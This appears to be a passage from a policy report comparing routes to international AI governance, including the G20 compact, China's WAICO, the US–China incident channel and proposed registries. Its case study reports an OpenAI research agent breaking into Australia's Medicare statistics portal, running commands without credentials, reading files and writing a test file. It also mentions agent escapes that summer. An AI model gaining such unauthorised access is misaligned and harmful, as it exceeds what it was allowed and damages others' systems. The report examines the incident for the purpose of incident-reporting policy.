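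The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. The G7 created the Board's predecessor, a forum of financial authorities, in 1999. The G20 turned the forum into the Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and expanded its membership to include China. The Board has a small secretariat at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Its members review one another's progress, but its decisions do not bind them. A body for AI could develop in the same way, starting with the G7 countries and expanding later, though the financial forum expanded to include China only after ten years and a financial crisis.

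Burnham also referred to the financial crisis in his UN speech on 22 September, recalling that the G20 responded in 2008 by forming small working groups, which agreed principles for each country to implement (ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU*, 2026). Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and he promised to work towards a "single set of global principles and standards" (NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027*). On a call with Macron in November, he repeated that AI would be at the top of the agenda (the British government's *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026).

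Burnham gave more detail to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. The first is that people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. The second is that developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. The third is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the fourth is that AI should serve the public good. The second and third together come close to describing the body this route requires, though Burnham has not proposed an organisation to run either.

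Britain could supply some of the expertise. Burnham offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute's experts had also given him a reason to hurry, writing in a letter that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, although the experts remained "highly uncertain".

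The G20 is small enough to negotiate in, and it includes the United States, China, 13 more of the 28 Bletchley countries and the EU. But it works by consensus, so Donald Trump could block the whole compact. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). A voluntary registry would probably have a better chance than the other guardrails, since the American government objects mainly to binding rules and sent its treasury secretary to the Paris meeting. Burnham could offer the registry separately if the compact stalled.

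Leaders are due to agree on the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, a year after Burnham announced it. He accepts that the world cannot wait that long. The members could start exchanging reports in early 2027 and use the summit to approve a system that already works.

They would also need to give it an institutional home before the politicians backing it leave office. Macron's presidency ends in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, and the Paris Call does not assign anyone to explore the cooperation mechanism. Britain hands the G20 presidency to South Korea at the end of 2027. South Korea might well take over the work, since it belongs to the Network and used the Bletchley summit to call for an international AI organisation, but a registry with its own staff would not depend on South Korea doing so.

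## China, the United States and the organisation planned in Shanghai

The United States and China both belong to the G20, the IAEA, the OPCW and the Basel Committee, so their rivalry does not rule out a shared institution. On AI, however, each has founded a group that the other has not joined. The American government launched the Network, and China has been building the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The two countries have also had a bilateral AI dialogue since September 2026.

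### From a speech to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang announced WAICO in July 2025 at an annual AI conference in Shanghai, along with a 13-point plan for governing AI. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement there on 16 July 2026, with António Guterres in attendance (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The next day, Xi Jinping called it a major move to answer the call of the global south (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

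Sputnik's Chinese service lists eight countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August, China's foreign minister put the number of founders at 38. At least three are Bletchley countries: China, Indonesia and Brazil, which News.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* (2026) names among the first signatories. No G7 or EU country has signed. Singapore, which has led all three of the Network's joint tests, is considering an invitation.

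The Russian foreign ministry has published the agreement. Anna Sytnik goes through its main provisions in Kommersant's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026). She sits on a Russian expert council on BRICS, the group of emerging economies.

| Part of an international body | What WAICO's founders agreed |
|---|---|
| Mandate | Cooperation on civilian AI, including safety, standards, training and a narrower digital divide |
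| Members | Open to every state |
| Legal personality | Status as an independent intergovernmental organisation |
| Secretariat | Based in Shanghai, with attention to regional balance |
| Budget | Annual contributions, plus gifts from states, companies and individuals if the council approves |
| Voting rule | One vote per country, by consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds majority |

On paper, the organisation planned in Shanghai is more complete than anything the Bletchley signatories have made together. China has no veto, and if all 38 founders voted, any 26 of them could overrule it. But Sytnik points out that equal votes do not guarantee an equal part in preparing decisions. The founders set no fixed rotation for the chair, and they will settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration. There is also no limit on what one donor may give and no public register of gifts,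 so a single government or company could end up paying for most of the work, and outsiders might not find out.

Signing the agreement did not bring it into force. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Chinese foreign ministry said on 9 November that China's legislature had approved the agreement, making China the first country to do so, and described the organisation as still being set up. Tatar-inform reports that Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month and told its diplomats to notify Beijing. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Until China, which keeps the official record of ratifications, confirms that date, it is safest to treat WAICO as founded but its agreement as not yet in force.

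WAICO's members have started meeting. The Tehran Times article *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing, where Iranian officials asked for affordable access to computing power and models. One official also wanted action against military AI, a subject the founders had left out of the organisation's work.

### What it would do about safety

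The founding agreement commits the members to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" and includes both safety and wider access among its aims, but the planned work is mostly about access. The members intend to train specialists, run joint projects, coordinate standards and match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said in November that the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for the global south. Kurir's *Kina poziva više zemalja da istraže puteve saradnje* (2026) reports that in October he had defended every country's right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently.

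These are sensible priorities for governments that have few AI specialists and little computing power, but they would not help much with a dangerous frontier model. WAICO has only two permanent organs, a council of members and a secretariat, and Sytnik notes that the founders provided no standing independent body of scientific experts. None of the published accounts mentions a testing laboratory or a duty on developers to submit their models. The founders have not yet proposed a testing department, though the council could presumably add one later, and Chinese companies might be more willing to cooperate with one in Shanghai than with the British institute.

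### A map of the institutions

A month before the signing, a paper by Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and texts. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and the fifth works in Rio de Janeiro.

They recorded who could join each body. They then gave it up to five points for formal structure, one each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Finally, they read its founding text and scored how strongly it emphasised certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. Five of these scores went into an index:

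orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

| Body or text | Orientation | Breadth of membership (0 to 1) | Formal structure (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| The Network | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would fill a real gap. No existing organisation was open to every state, regardless of political values, and also centred its agenda on development. The only other entry in their comparison that met these criteria was a declaration China issued in 2023. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies made development central, and most scored zero on it.

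The gap is probably real, but the index has to be read carefully. It adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that fully embraced all five would score +1 and appear to favour development. A text that gave equal weight to development and safety would score zero on those two terms, as would a text that ignored both. The index therefore cannot show whether WAICO might take safety as seriously as development. The Network's three points for structure also look generous, since it has no staff or budget of its own. The researchers acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they did not formally test for this.

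They also predicted that developing countries would make up most of WAICO's members, that the founders would set no political condition for joining, and that few members would also belong to GPAI, the OECD-hosted partnership (Brazil and Serbia belong to both). All three predictions have held up so far. The score for formal structure is already out of date, because the agreement supplies most of what was missing in June.

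### A rival or a supplement

Guey and colleagues consider three roles for WAICO: a competitor to the Western clubs, a complement to the UN, or a place where developing countries work out a common position before they go to larger forums. They think the third fits best and call it "a caucus with an address". Guterres seems to see WAICO as a complement to the UN. At its launch he described it as a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative, and its founders accept the UN as the central venue.

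*Waico*, a commentary in Singapore's Business Times, warns against dismissing the organisation as mere show, because even without formal authority it could shape how the world uses AI. This is plausible. If WAICO trains a country's officials on Chinese systems and helps it buy them, the country will probably adopt the technical standards that come with them. The country would still be choosing to do so, though, and the Network's members also hope that others will copy their methods.

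The American government appears to see WAICO as a rival. According to Sytnik, it has drafted a warning that states which join a competing Chinese system may lose their place in Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Kazakhstan joined the alliance in June and WAICO in July, so it may be the test case. If Washington carried out the warning, which is only a draft, countries would have to choose a side, and WAICO would become a rival bloc even though its rules allow members to belong to both.

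### China and the Network

China did not sign the Seoul texts from which the Network grew, and the American aim of countering "authoritarian influence" makes an invitation unlikely. The members have tended to work by consensus, so one objection would probably keep China out.

China's counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. It began as a coalition of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a government think tank on telecommunications, rather than as a new state laboratory with its own testers. The Network would therefore have to decide whether the association could represent the Chinese government or whether a ministry should take the seat.

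The first argument for admitting China is that people all over the world download its open-weight models, which the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, considers dangerous. If he is right, testers elsewhere would benefit from talking to the institutions that know these models best. Chinese researchers can also already use the methods in the Network's published guide to automated evaluation, but the Network's members learn nothing in return about how the Chinese apply them.

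The main argument against admission is the risk of leaks. A full report on a cyber test might describe the weaknesses a model found or the prompts that got past its safeguards. The test questions are also sensitive, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass. This risk is greater with the Chinese association because one of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, builds its own models. American companies might also stop cooperating with the British or Japanese institute if they thought their secrets could reach Beijing through a shared meeting.

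These objections apply to secret results, and the Network doesn't require its members to share any. It could invite the Chinese association, as a guest without a vote, to a single exercise on an open-weight model with published questions. The exercise would reveal nothing that an outsider couldn't download, and would show whether Chinese and other testers get the same answers. It would also partly test the hope Matt Clifford expressed at Bletchley that Chinese and Western standards might converge. But the Americans would still have to agree to the invitation, and the association could not be sure of being invited again.

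### What the American government will accept

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick remade the American institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST, he told it to improve the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. He also told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Those instructions allow it to compare test methods with its partners but leave it little room to campaign for an international inspectorate.

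American officials have been blunter at the UN. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI, and a year later he warned it against a drift toward global governance. Donald Trump proposed to the General Assembly in September 2025 that an AI system be used to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, but he did not propose inspections of AI itself.

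The Trump administration prefers to deal with technology companies directly. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord gives foreign governments no role, but an international body could still use it if the companies let their auditors share findings abroad.

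The president's own remarks leave a little more room. After meeting Xi in November, he said both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not at the cost of "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). He also announced "joint guardrails" without describing them. Together, these statements suggest that the American government will talk to China about risks and accept voluntary standards, but will refuse any outside body with authority over American developers. WAICO, a treaty agency and a UN inspectorate would all struggle under that policy.

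### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024, while Joe Biden was president. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as being about security and risk. The Chinese side saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like the two countries' climate talks.

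Trump and Xi put AI back on the agenda when they met in Beijing in May 2026. In September, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI and trade in New York. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security.

The leaders approved the idea in Washington later that week. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which says the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. The White House said both leaders would use the term, but Chinese state media still write "AI".

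The two governments also emphasise different things. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected an exchange of best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This is close to the Network's work. Xi has spoken more broadly of better communication and coordination, and of keeping AI under human control (HotNews' *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*).

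The White House promised the next exchange by November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the promise was kept at the leaders' level. Bessent reported one result, that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he first applied this to "any military decisions" and then to major operations. The Reuters account in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, mentions neither a working session on testing methods nor the opening of the incident channel, so it is too early to count either as done.

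Most of the channel's rules are still unsettled. When the governments announced it, InfoCom noted that they had not said when it would start, which incidents would qualify or what information they would exchange. Specialists interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American broadcaster VOA, disagree about which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects an alert when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Most of the escapes in the summer of 2026 would have met Triolo's test if they had reached Chinese or American sites, but they would not have met Chan's.

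Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it hasn't heard of. American companies have no general legal duty to report them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, the support of two presidents creates "a channel rather than a process". Triolo suggests that the existing safety institutes could supply the technical staff. That would give the Chinese association and the American centre a reason to talk even if China stayed outside the Network.

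### Starting with two countries

An agreement between the United States and China has a large advantage over the other routes because most frontier developers are based in those two countries, and their refusal to join would do the most damage to any wider body. Agreements between two major powers have also preceded wider ones. In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union proposed identical drafts of the NPT, which other countries amended and nearly all eventually joined. In November 2014, Barack Obama and Xi announced their climate targets together, a year before almost every government adopted the Paris climate agreement.

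The climate precedent also shows how fragile such deals are, since Trump has twice taken the United States out of the Paris agreement. A hotline is even easier to abandon. Beijing suspended one with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little. In Shenzhen, Xi warned Trump again about Taiwan. The AI channel could therefore be unavailable in a crisis, when the two countries would need it most.

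Competition limits the talks even when relations are good. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, although American developers had disclosed several attacks by their own models that summer. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He still thought talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence.

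The other signatories have a different complaint, which is that neither government has promised to tell anyone else what it learns through the channel. When an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, the country that most needed to know was Australia, which is outside the channel. The two powers may also agree on rules that suit only themselves, such as keeping all test results secret.

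That is a good reason not to rely on the channel alone, but it doesn't justify opposing it. The other 26 Bletchley countries lose nothing when Washington and Beijing warn each other about a runaway agent, and they have no realistic way to force both into a larger body first. While the rules are still unwritten, they could ask for a promise to alert any third country that an incident affects, and for incident categories that a wider registry could also use. The American centre could take the second request to the Network, where it already has a seat, provided the White House allowed it to share what it had agreed with China.

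## One incident under each route

In June 2026, an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI broke into an Australian government website. The United States and Australia have been allies for decades, signed the Bletchley Declaration and belong to the Network. A warning should have been easy to pass on, but Australia waited 83 days for one. If the routes would have made little difference here, they are unlikely to help much between countries that trust each other less.

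### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the portal publishes statistics about it, mostly for researchers. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare portal.

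According to OpenAI's later email, the model found a way to run its instructions on the server there without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* notes that the portal does not hold personal data. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calls the impact "relatively minor" and describes the agent's dealings with three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". That description is hard to reconcile with the failed attempt at one of the three, the Institute of Health and Welfare's site.

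OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September. It told the government it had spent the intervening weeks "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to a public address for reporting security flaws, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

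Albanese was right to complain about the delay in the notification. His complaint about its manner is a little weaker, because Services Australia runs that address to receive such tip-offs, though it is reasonable to expect a phone call from a company whose agent has broken into a government server.

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Nobody noticed it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew about it for 29 days before Australia did, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office from within the Australian government. A duty to report could have shortened only the 29 days. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within three days of finding the breach, Services Australia would have heard on 15 August, still 57 days after it happened. Most of the delay occurred because nobody detected the breach, and OpenAI wasn't the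 only one to miss it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian investigation will also examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion.

### Who would have warned Australia

Australia needed help to hear about the incident sooner and to see OpenAI's records. It could investigate its own server without an international body, and could also consider on its own whether the agent's actions broke Australian law on computer intrusion, a question a taskforce is now examining. In the table below, T marks an answer based on a published text, including a text that has no rule on the point, and I marks an inference.

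| Route | Who must hear of the breach | How soon | Who may inspect | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised Network | Australia's institute, if the American one passes on the news (I) | No deadline (T) | Nobody (T) | Nothing (I) |
| Treaty agency | The agency and Australia, through the American government (I) | At once, on the nuclear model (I) | The agency, for chips and data centres (T); for an agent's logs (I) | Loss of chip supplies or market access (T) |
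| UN institution | Other governments, if the incident is "serious" (T) | No deadline (T) | Someone whom the institution enables to verify (T), with OpenAI's consent (I) | A debate in the General Assembly (I) |
| Incident registry | The new body, directly from OpenAI (T) | No deadline (T) | Nobody (T) | Nothing (T) |
| US–China channel | China, if the incident threatens national security (T) | No published deadline (T) | Nobody (I) | Nothing (I) |

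Australia's institute already belongs to the Network, but no other member seems to have warned it before it heard from Services Australia. A charter could require each institute to name a duty officer, and the warning would then have gone to that officer instead of a public inbox. But OpenAI would first have had to tell CAISI, which cannot require such reports.

A treaty could set a firmer rule. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to immediately notify, directly or through the IAEA, any country that a radioactive release may affect. The United States, China and Australia have joined the convention. A similar AI treaty would work only if Congress also required companies to report.

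The treaty proposals also fit this incident badly. Belfield's inspectors would check chips, training runs and finished models, whereas an investigator in this case would want the agent's logs. The penalties are also too large, since no government would restrict trade over a small test file on a statistics server. The threat of losing chips would hardly worry the country whose companies design most of them. An agency would need milder sanctions, such as a published finding of fault.

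Even a clear right to inspect may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of any site in another member country, which may not refuse. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years. Australia would probably have preferred to phone the US government rather than demand an inspection.

Albanese was among the leaders who endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call on 21 September, about two days after his office heard of the breach. The leaders ask for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" in the text published by Finland's president, but they do not say who would receive the reports or define "serious", so an incident that Marles considered minor might not qualify. Their proposed institution would also convene states over capability thresholds, but breaking into an outdated website does not necessarily cross one.

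The UN system has a precedent for a strict deadline. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a country must report a possible international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. But those regulations are based on the WHO's founding treaty, and an office created by the General Assembly would have no such treaty. If OpenAI refused to cooperate, Australia could only complain to the Assembly.

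The scientists' registry comes closest to covering this incident, because the developer would have to report it. But developers would have to report only failures of containment, and OpenAI could argue that nothing had escaped because it had sent the agent onto the internet to do research. The registry should therefore also cover unauthorised access to someone else's system, which the victim can help to confirm.

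The Paris Call's wording fits this incident better. Its signatories want early warnings of "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports. But "serious" again leaves room for argument, and Australia is not a signatory, although OpenAI joined two months after its email to Services Australia. According to ABC Color, governments also promised in Paris to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, a promise that could matter a great deal in a worse case but not in this one.

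The channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia, but the Five Eyes, an older intelligence partnership between Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and New Zealand, might have. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to share sensitive AI reports through it, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Washington and Canberra therefore already had a secure way to talk, but no rule required OpenAI to tell either government about the incident.

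Australia may be able to write part of that rule alone. The government could introduce AI safety legislation in 2027 that requires any developer selling in Australia to report break-ins promptly. This would help a country whose market developers value, but it would help much less if the next agent broke into a server in Rwanda.

### One central body or several

OpenAI could have reported the same breach to a national institute, a UN office or a registry. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, uses the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements to examine whether AI governance should have one centre or many.

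A central body has more political weight than a fragmented system. World Trade Organization rules, for example, influence environmental treaties because negotiators try to avoid a conflict with them. A central body can also save its members money and effort. Canada shows how much effort a fragmented system takes. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, convened a meeting of like-minded ministers, and its prime minister endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call. In October Canada renewed its AI partnership with Britain, and in November it signed the Paris Call. It also belongs to the Network. A smaller government could not staff this many meetings. When reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international efforts, Solomon pointed to legislation at home (Karadeglija, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

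However, large institutions are slow. The first round of world trade talks in 1947 took seven months and involved 23 countries, while the Uruguay Round, with 123, took more than seven years. Cihon and his co-authors also worry that a central body may be brittle. If it cannot adapt, or a powerful group captures it, no other institution is ready to do its work.

A body with many members also tends to require less of each. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement let countries set their own targets partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Similarly, Australia, Canada, Japan and the EU might agree on a three-day deadline for an AI registry, but would probably have to give it up to bring in the United States. A strict registry without the United States would have been little use in the Medicare breach unless its members applied the deadline to foreign companies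 through their own laws.

When there are several bodies, governments can choose the one that suits them. In the 1980s, rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN agency to the trade negotiations, where they had more bargaining power. Something similar may be happening with AI. Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and three days later his government announced the incident channel with China, which carries few obligations. Governments that want stricter rules can also change forums. Supporters of a landmine ban negotiated their 1997 treaty outside the UN's disarmament talks after those talks disappointed them.

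Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace. In *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi replied to the calls for new institutions. They thought rivalry between states made a strong new body unrealistic, and preferred to strengthen and better coordinate existing organisations.

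Each view suits some jobs better than others. Incident reports are most useful when they all go to one office, since an office that sees only a third of them may miss a pattern. Testing is better done by several laboratories, which can catch one another's mistakes. The Medicare case is a stronger argument for collecting reports in one place than for giving one body authority over AI.

### The routes side by side

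The next table compares the routes on seven points. The times come from precedents and announced dates. The entries on independence and cost are judgements.

| | Recognised Network | Treaty agency | UN institution | Evaluation and incident body | WAICO | US–China channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to start | June 2027 for a summit declaration | About 4 to 17 years | Months for an Assembly body; 3 years or more for a convention | Early 2027 for voluntary reports | Founders signed in July 2026 | Governments announced it in September 2026 |
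| Members | 9 countries and the EU | States that ratify | Up to 193 countries | States and companies that sign | 38 founders by August 2026 | 2 |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Compulsory, if the treaty provides for it | Voluntary without a treaty | Voluntary for tests; unnecessary for incident reports | None in the plans | None in the plans |
| Binding force | None | Strong for its parties | None from the Assembly | None at first | On members, once in force | None |
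| Independence | Low | High, with its own staff and budget | Fairly high | Depends on the host | Uncertain, as one donor could dominate | None |
| Cost | Low | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Very low |
| Ease of exit | Very easy | Notice, perhaps 90 days | Members must leave the UN to quit an Assembly body, but can ignore it | Easy | By leaving the agreement | Very easy |

The quick routes are quick mostly because they are the easiest to leave. A treaty agency has better access and more binding force, but only for states that join.

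The signatories have also spread their support unevenly. The table below groups them by what they have joined, using the launch list for the Finnish and Norwegian call and the Dutch government's list for the Paris Call.

| Signatories | Seat in the Network | Finnish and Norwegian call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore, European Union | Yes | Yes | No |
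| France, Japan, United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Korea, United States | Yes | No | No |
| Netherlands | Only through the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Germany, Ireland, Spain | Only through the EU | Yes | No |
| Italy | Only through the EU | No | No |
| Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | No | Yes | No |
| Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, Ukraine | No | No | No |

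Nine of the 28 countries have their own seat in the Network, five are represented only through the EU, and 14 are not represented. The EU's own seat brings the total to ten. Of the nine countries with their own seat, only Canada signed both texts.

Some entries may be out of date or disputed. For example, about a dozen more states had joined the Finnish and Norwegian call by November. Reports differ on whether Japan endorsed the Paris Call at its launch. Global News lists Japan among the endorsers, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* does not.

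Twelve countries, including China, India and Brazil, have joined none of the three. The United States has joined only the Network. A coalition of the countries that signed most often would include several good testers and one or two modest-sized frontier developers, but not the country whose company broke into the Medicare portal.

### Combining the routes

Governments do not have to pick only one route, and the signatories of both recent texts want to build on existing arrangements.

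The most natural combination would make the Network the technical arm of a later UN or treaty body. The OPCW already works this way. Its inspectors collect samples, and national laboratories in member countries analyse them. A laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests to keep its designation. The OPCW sends each sample to at least two laboratories, so a suspicious government does not have to trust a single laboratory's result.

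An AI agency could similarly obtain an agent's logs from a developer and ask two institutes, say Singapore's and Britain's, to work out what went wrong, so it would need far fewer specialists of its own. The institutes would gain a legal right to see evidence they now have to ask for.

Copying the OPCW would raise two problems. Its laboratories receive samples without knowing where they came from, whereas an institute would probably recognise a well-known company's model from its writing style. China and the 13 other signatory countries outside the Network might also refuse to accept findings from a group they cannot join, so the agency would have to let any country's institute, including a Chinese one, take its designation tests. The American government might object to that, but its objection would be weaker if every candidate had to pass the same test.

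A registry could also operate alongside the US–China channel. The two powers would still use the channel for urgent warnings, privately, and would send the registry a short summary once the danger had passed. If they had also promised to warn any affected third country, this arrangement would have helped Australia, provided that OpenAI had first told the US government.

### Whether voluntary agreements lead to binding ones

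Most combinations rely on governments starting with something voluntary and making it binding later. The best evidence that this can work comes from the rules on reporting nuclear accidents. In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on what countries should report when radioactive material might cross a border. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce the accident for two days, by which time workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Negotiators used the guidelines as a basis for the Early Notification Convention, which governments adopted that September. It came into force a month later.

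Without the guidelines, the convention would surely have taken longer. But the negotiators also had an existing agency, a disaster that frightened everyone and a superpower with good reason to look cooperative. The Medicare breach was much too small to have the same effect as that disaster.

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, doubts that voluntary AI agreements will be effective. He told Global News that he had nothing against the content of the Paris Call, but that without regulators to follow it up "it will never work". Nobody yet checks the commitments that companies made in Seoul, which gives his argument some support. After a signing ceremony, a government can also claim to have acted, which can reduce the pressure on its parliament to pass a law.

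This objection is strongest for governments that could legislate now. Canada and Australia could already require developers to report break-ins that affect their citizens, so a voluntary text could easily become an excuse not to. The objection is weaker for the United States, because there is no binding agreement that the present American government would sign, and so none for a voluntary text to delay.

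It also depends on what the voluntary text contains. The IAEA's guidelines were useful in 1986 because they already set out in detail what to report. In the version the Élysée published, the Paris signatories write of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" in incident reporting and verification, but set no date for them. A voluntary registry with a definition of unauthorised access, a named recipient and a three-day deadline would be a better starting point. Australia's legislators could copy those clauses into a law in 2027, whether or not any other country had agreed to be bound by them.
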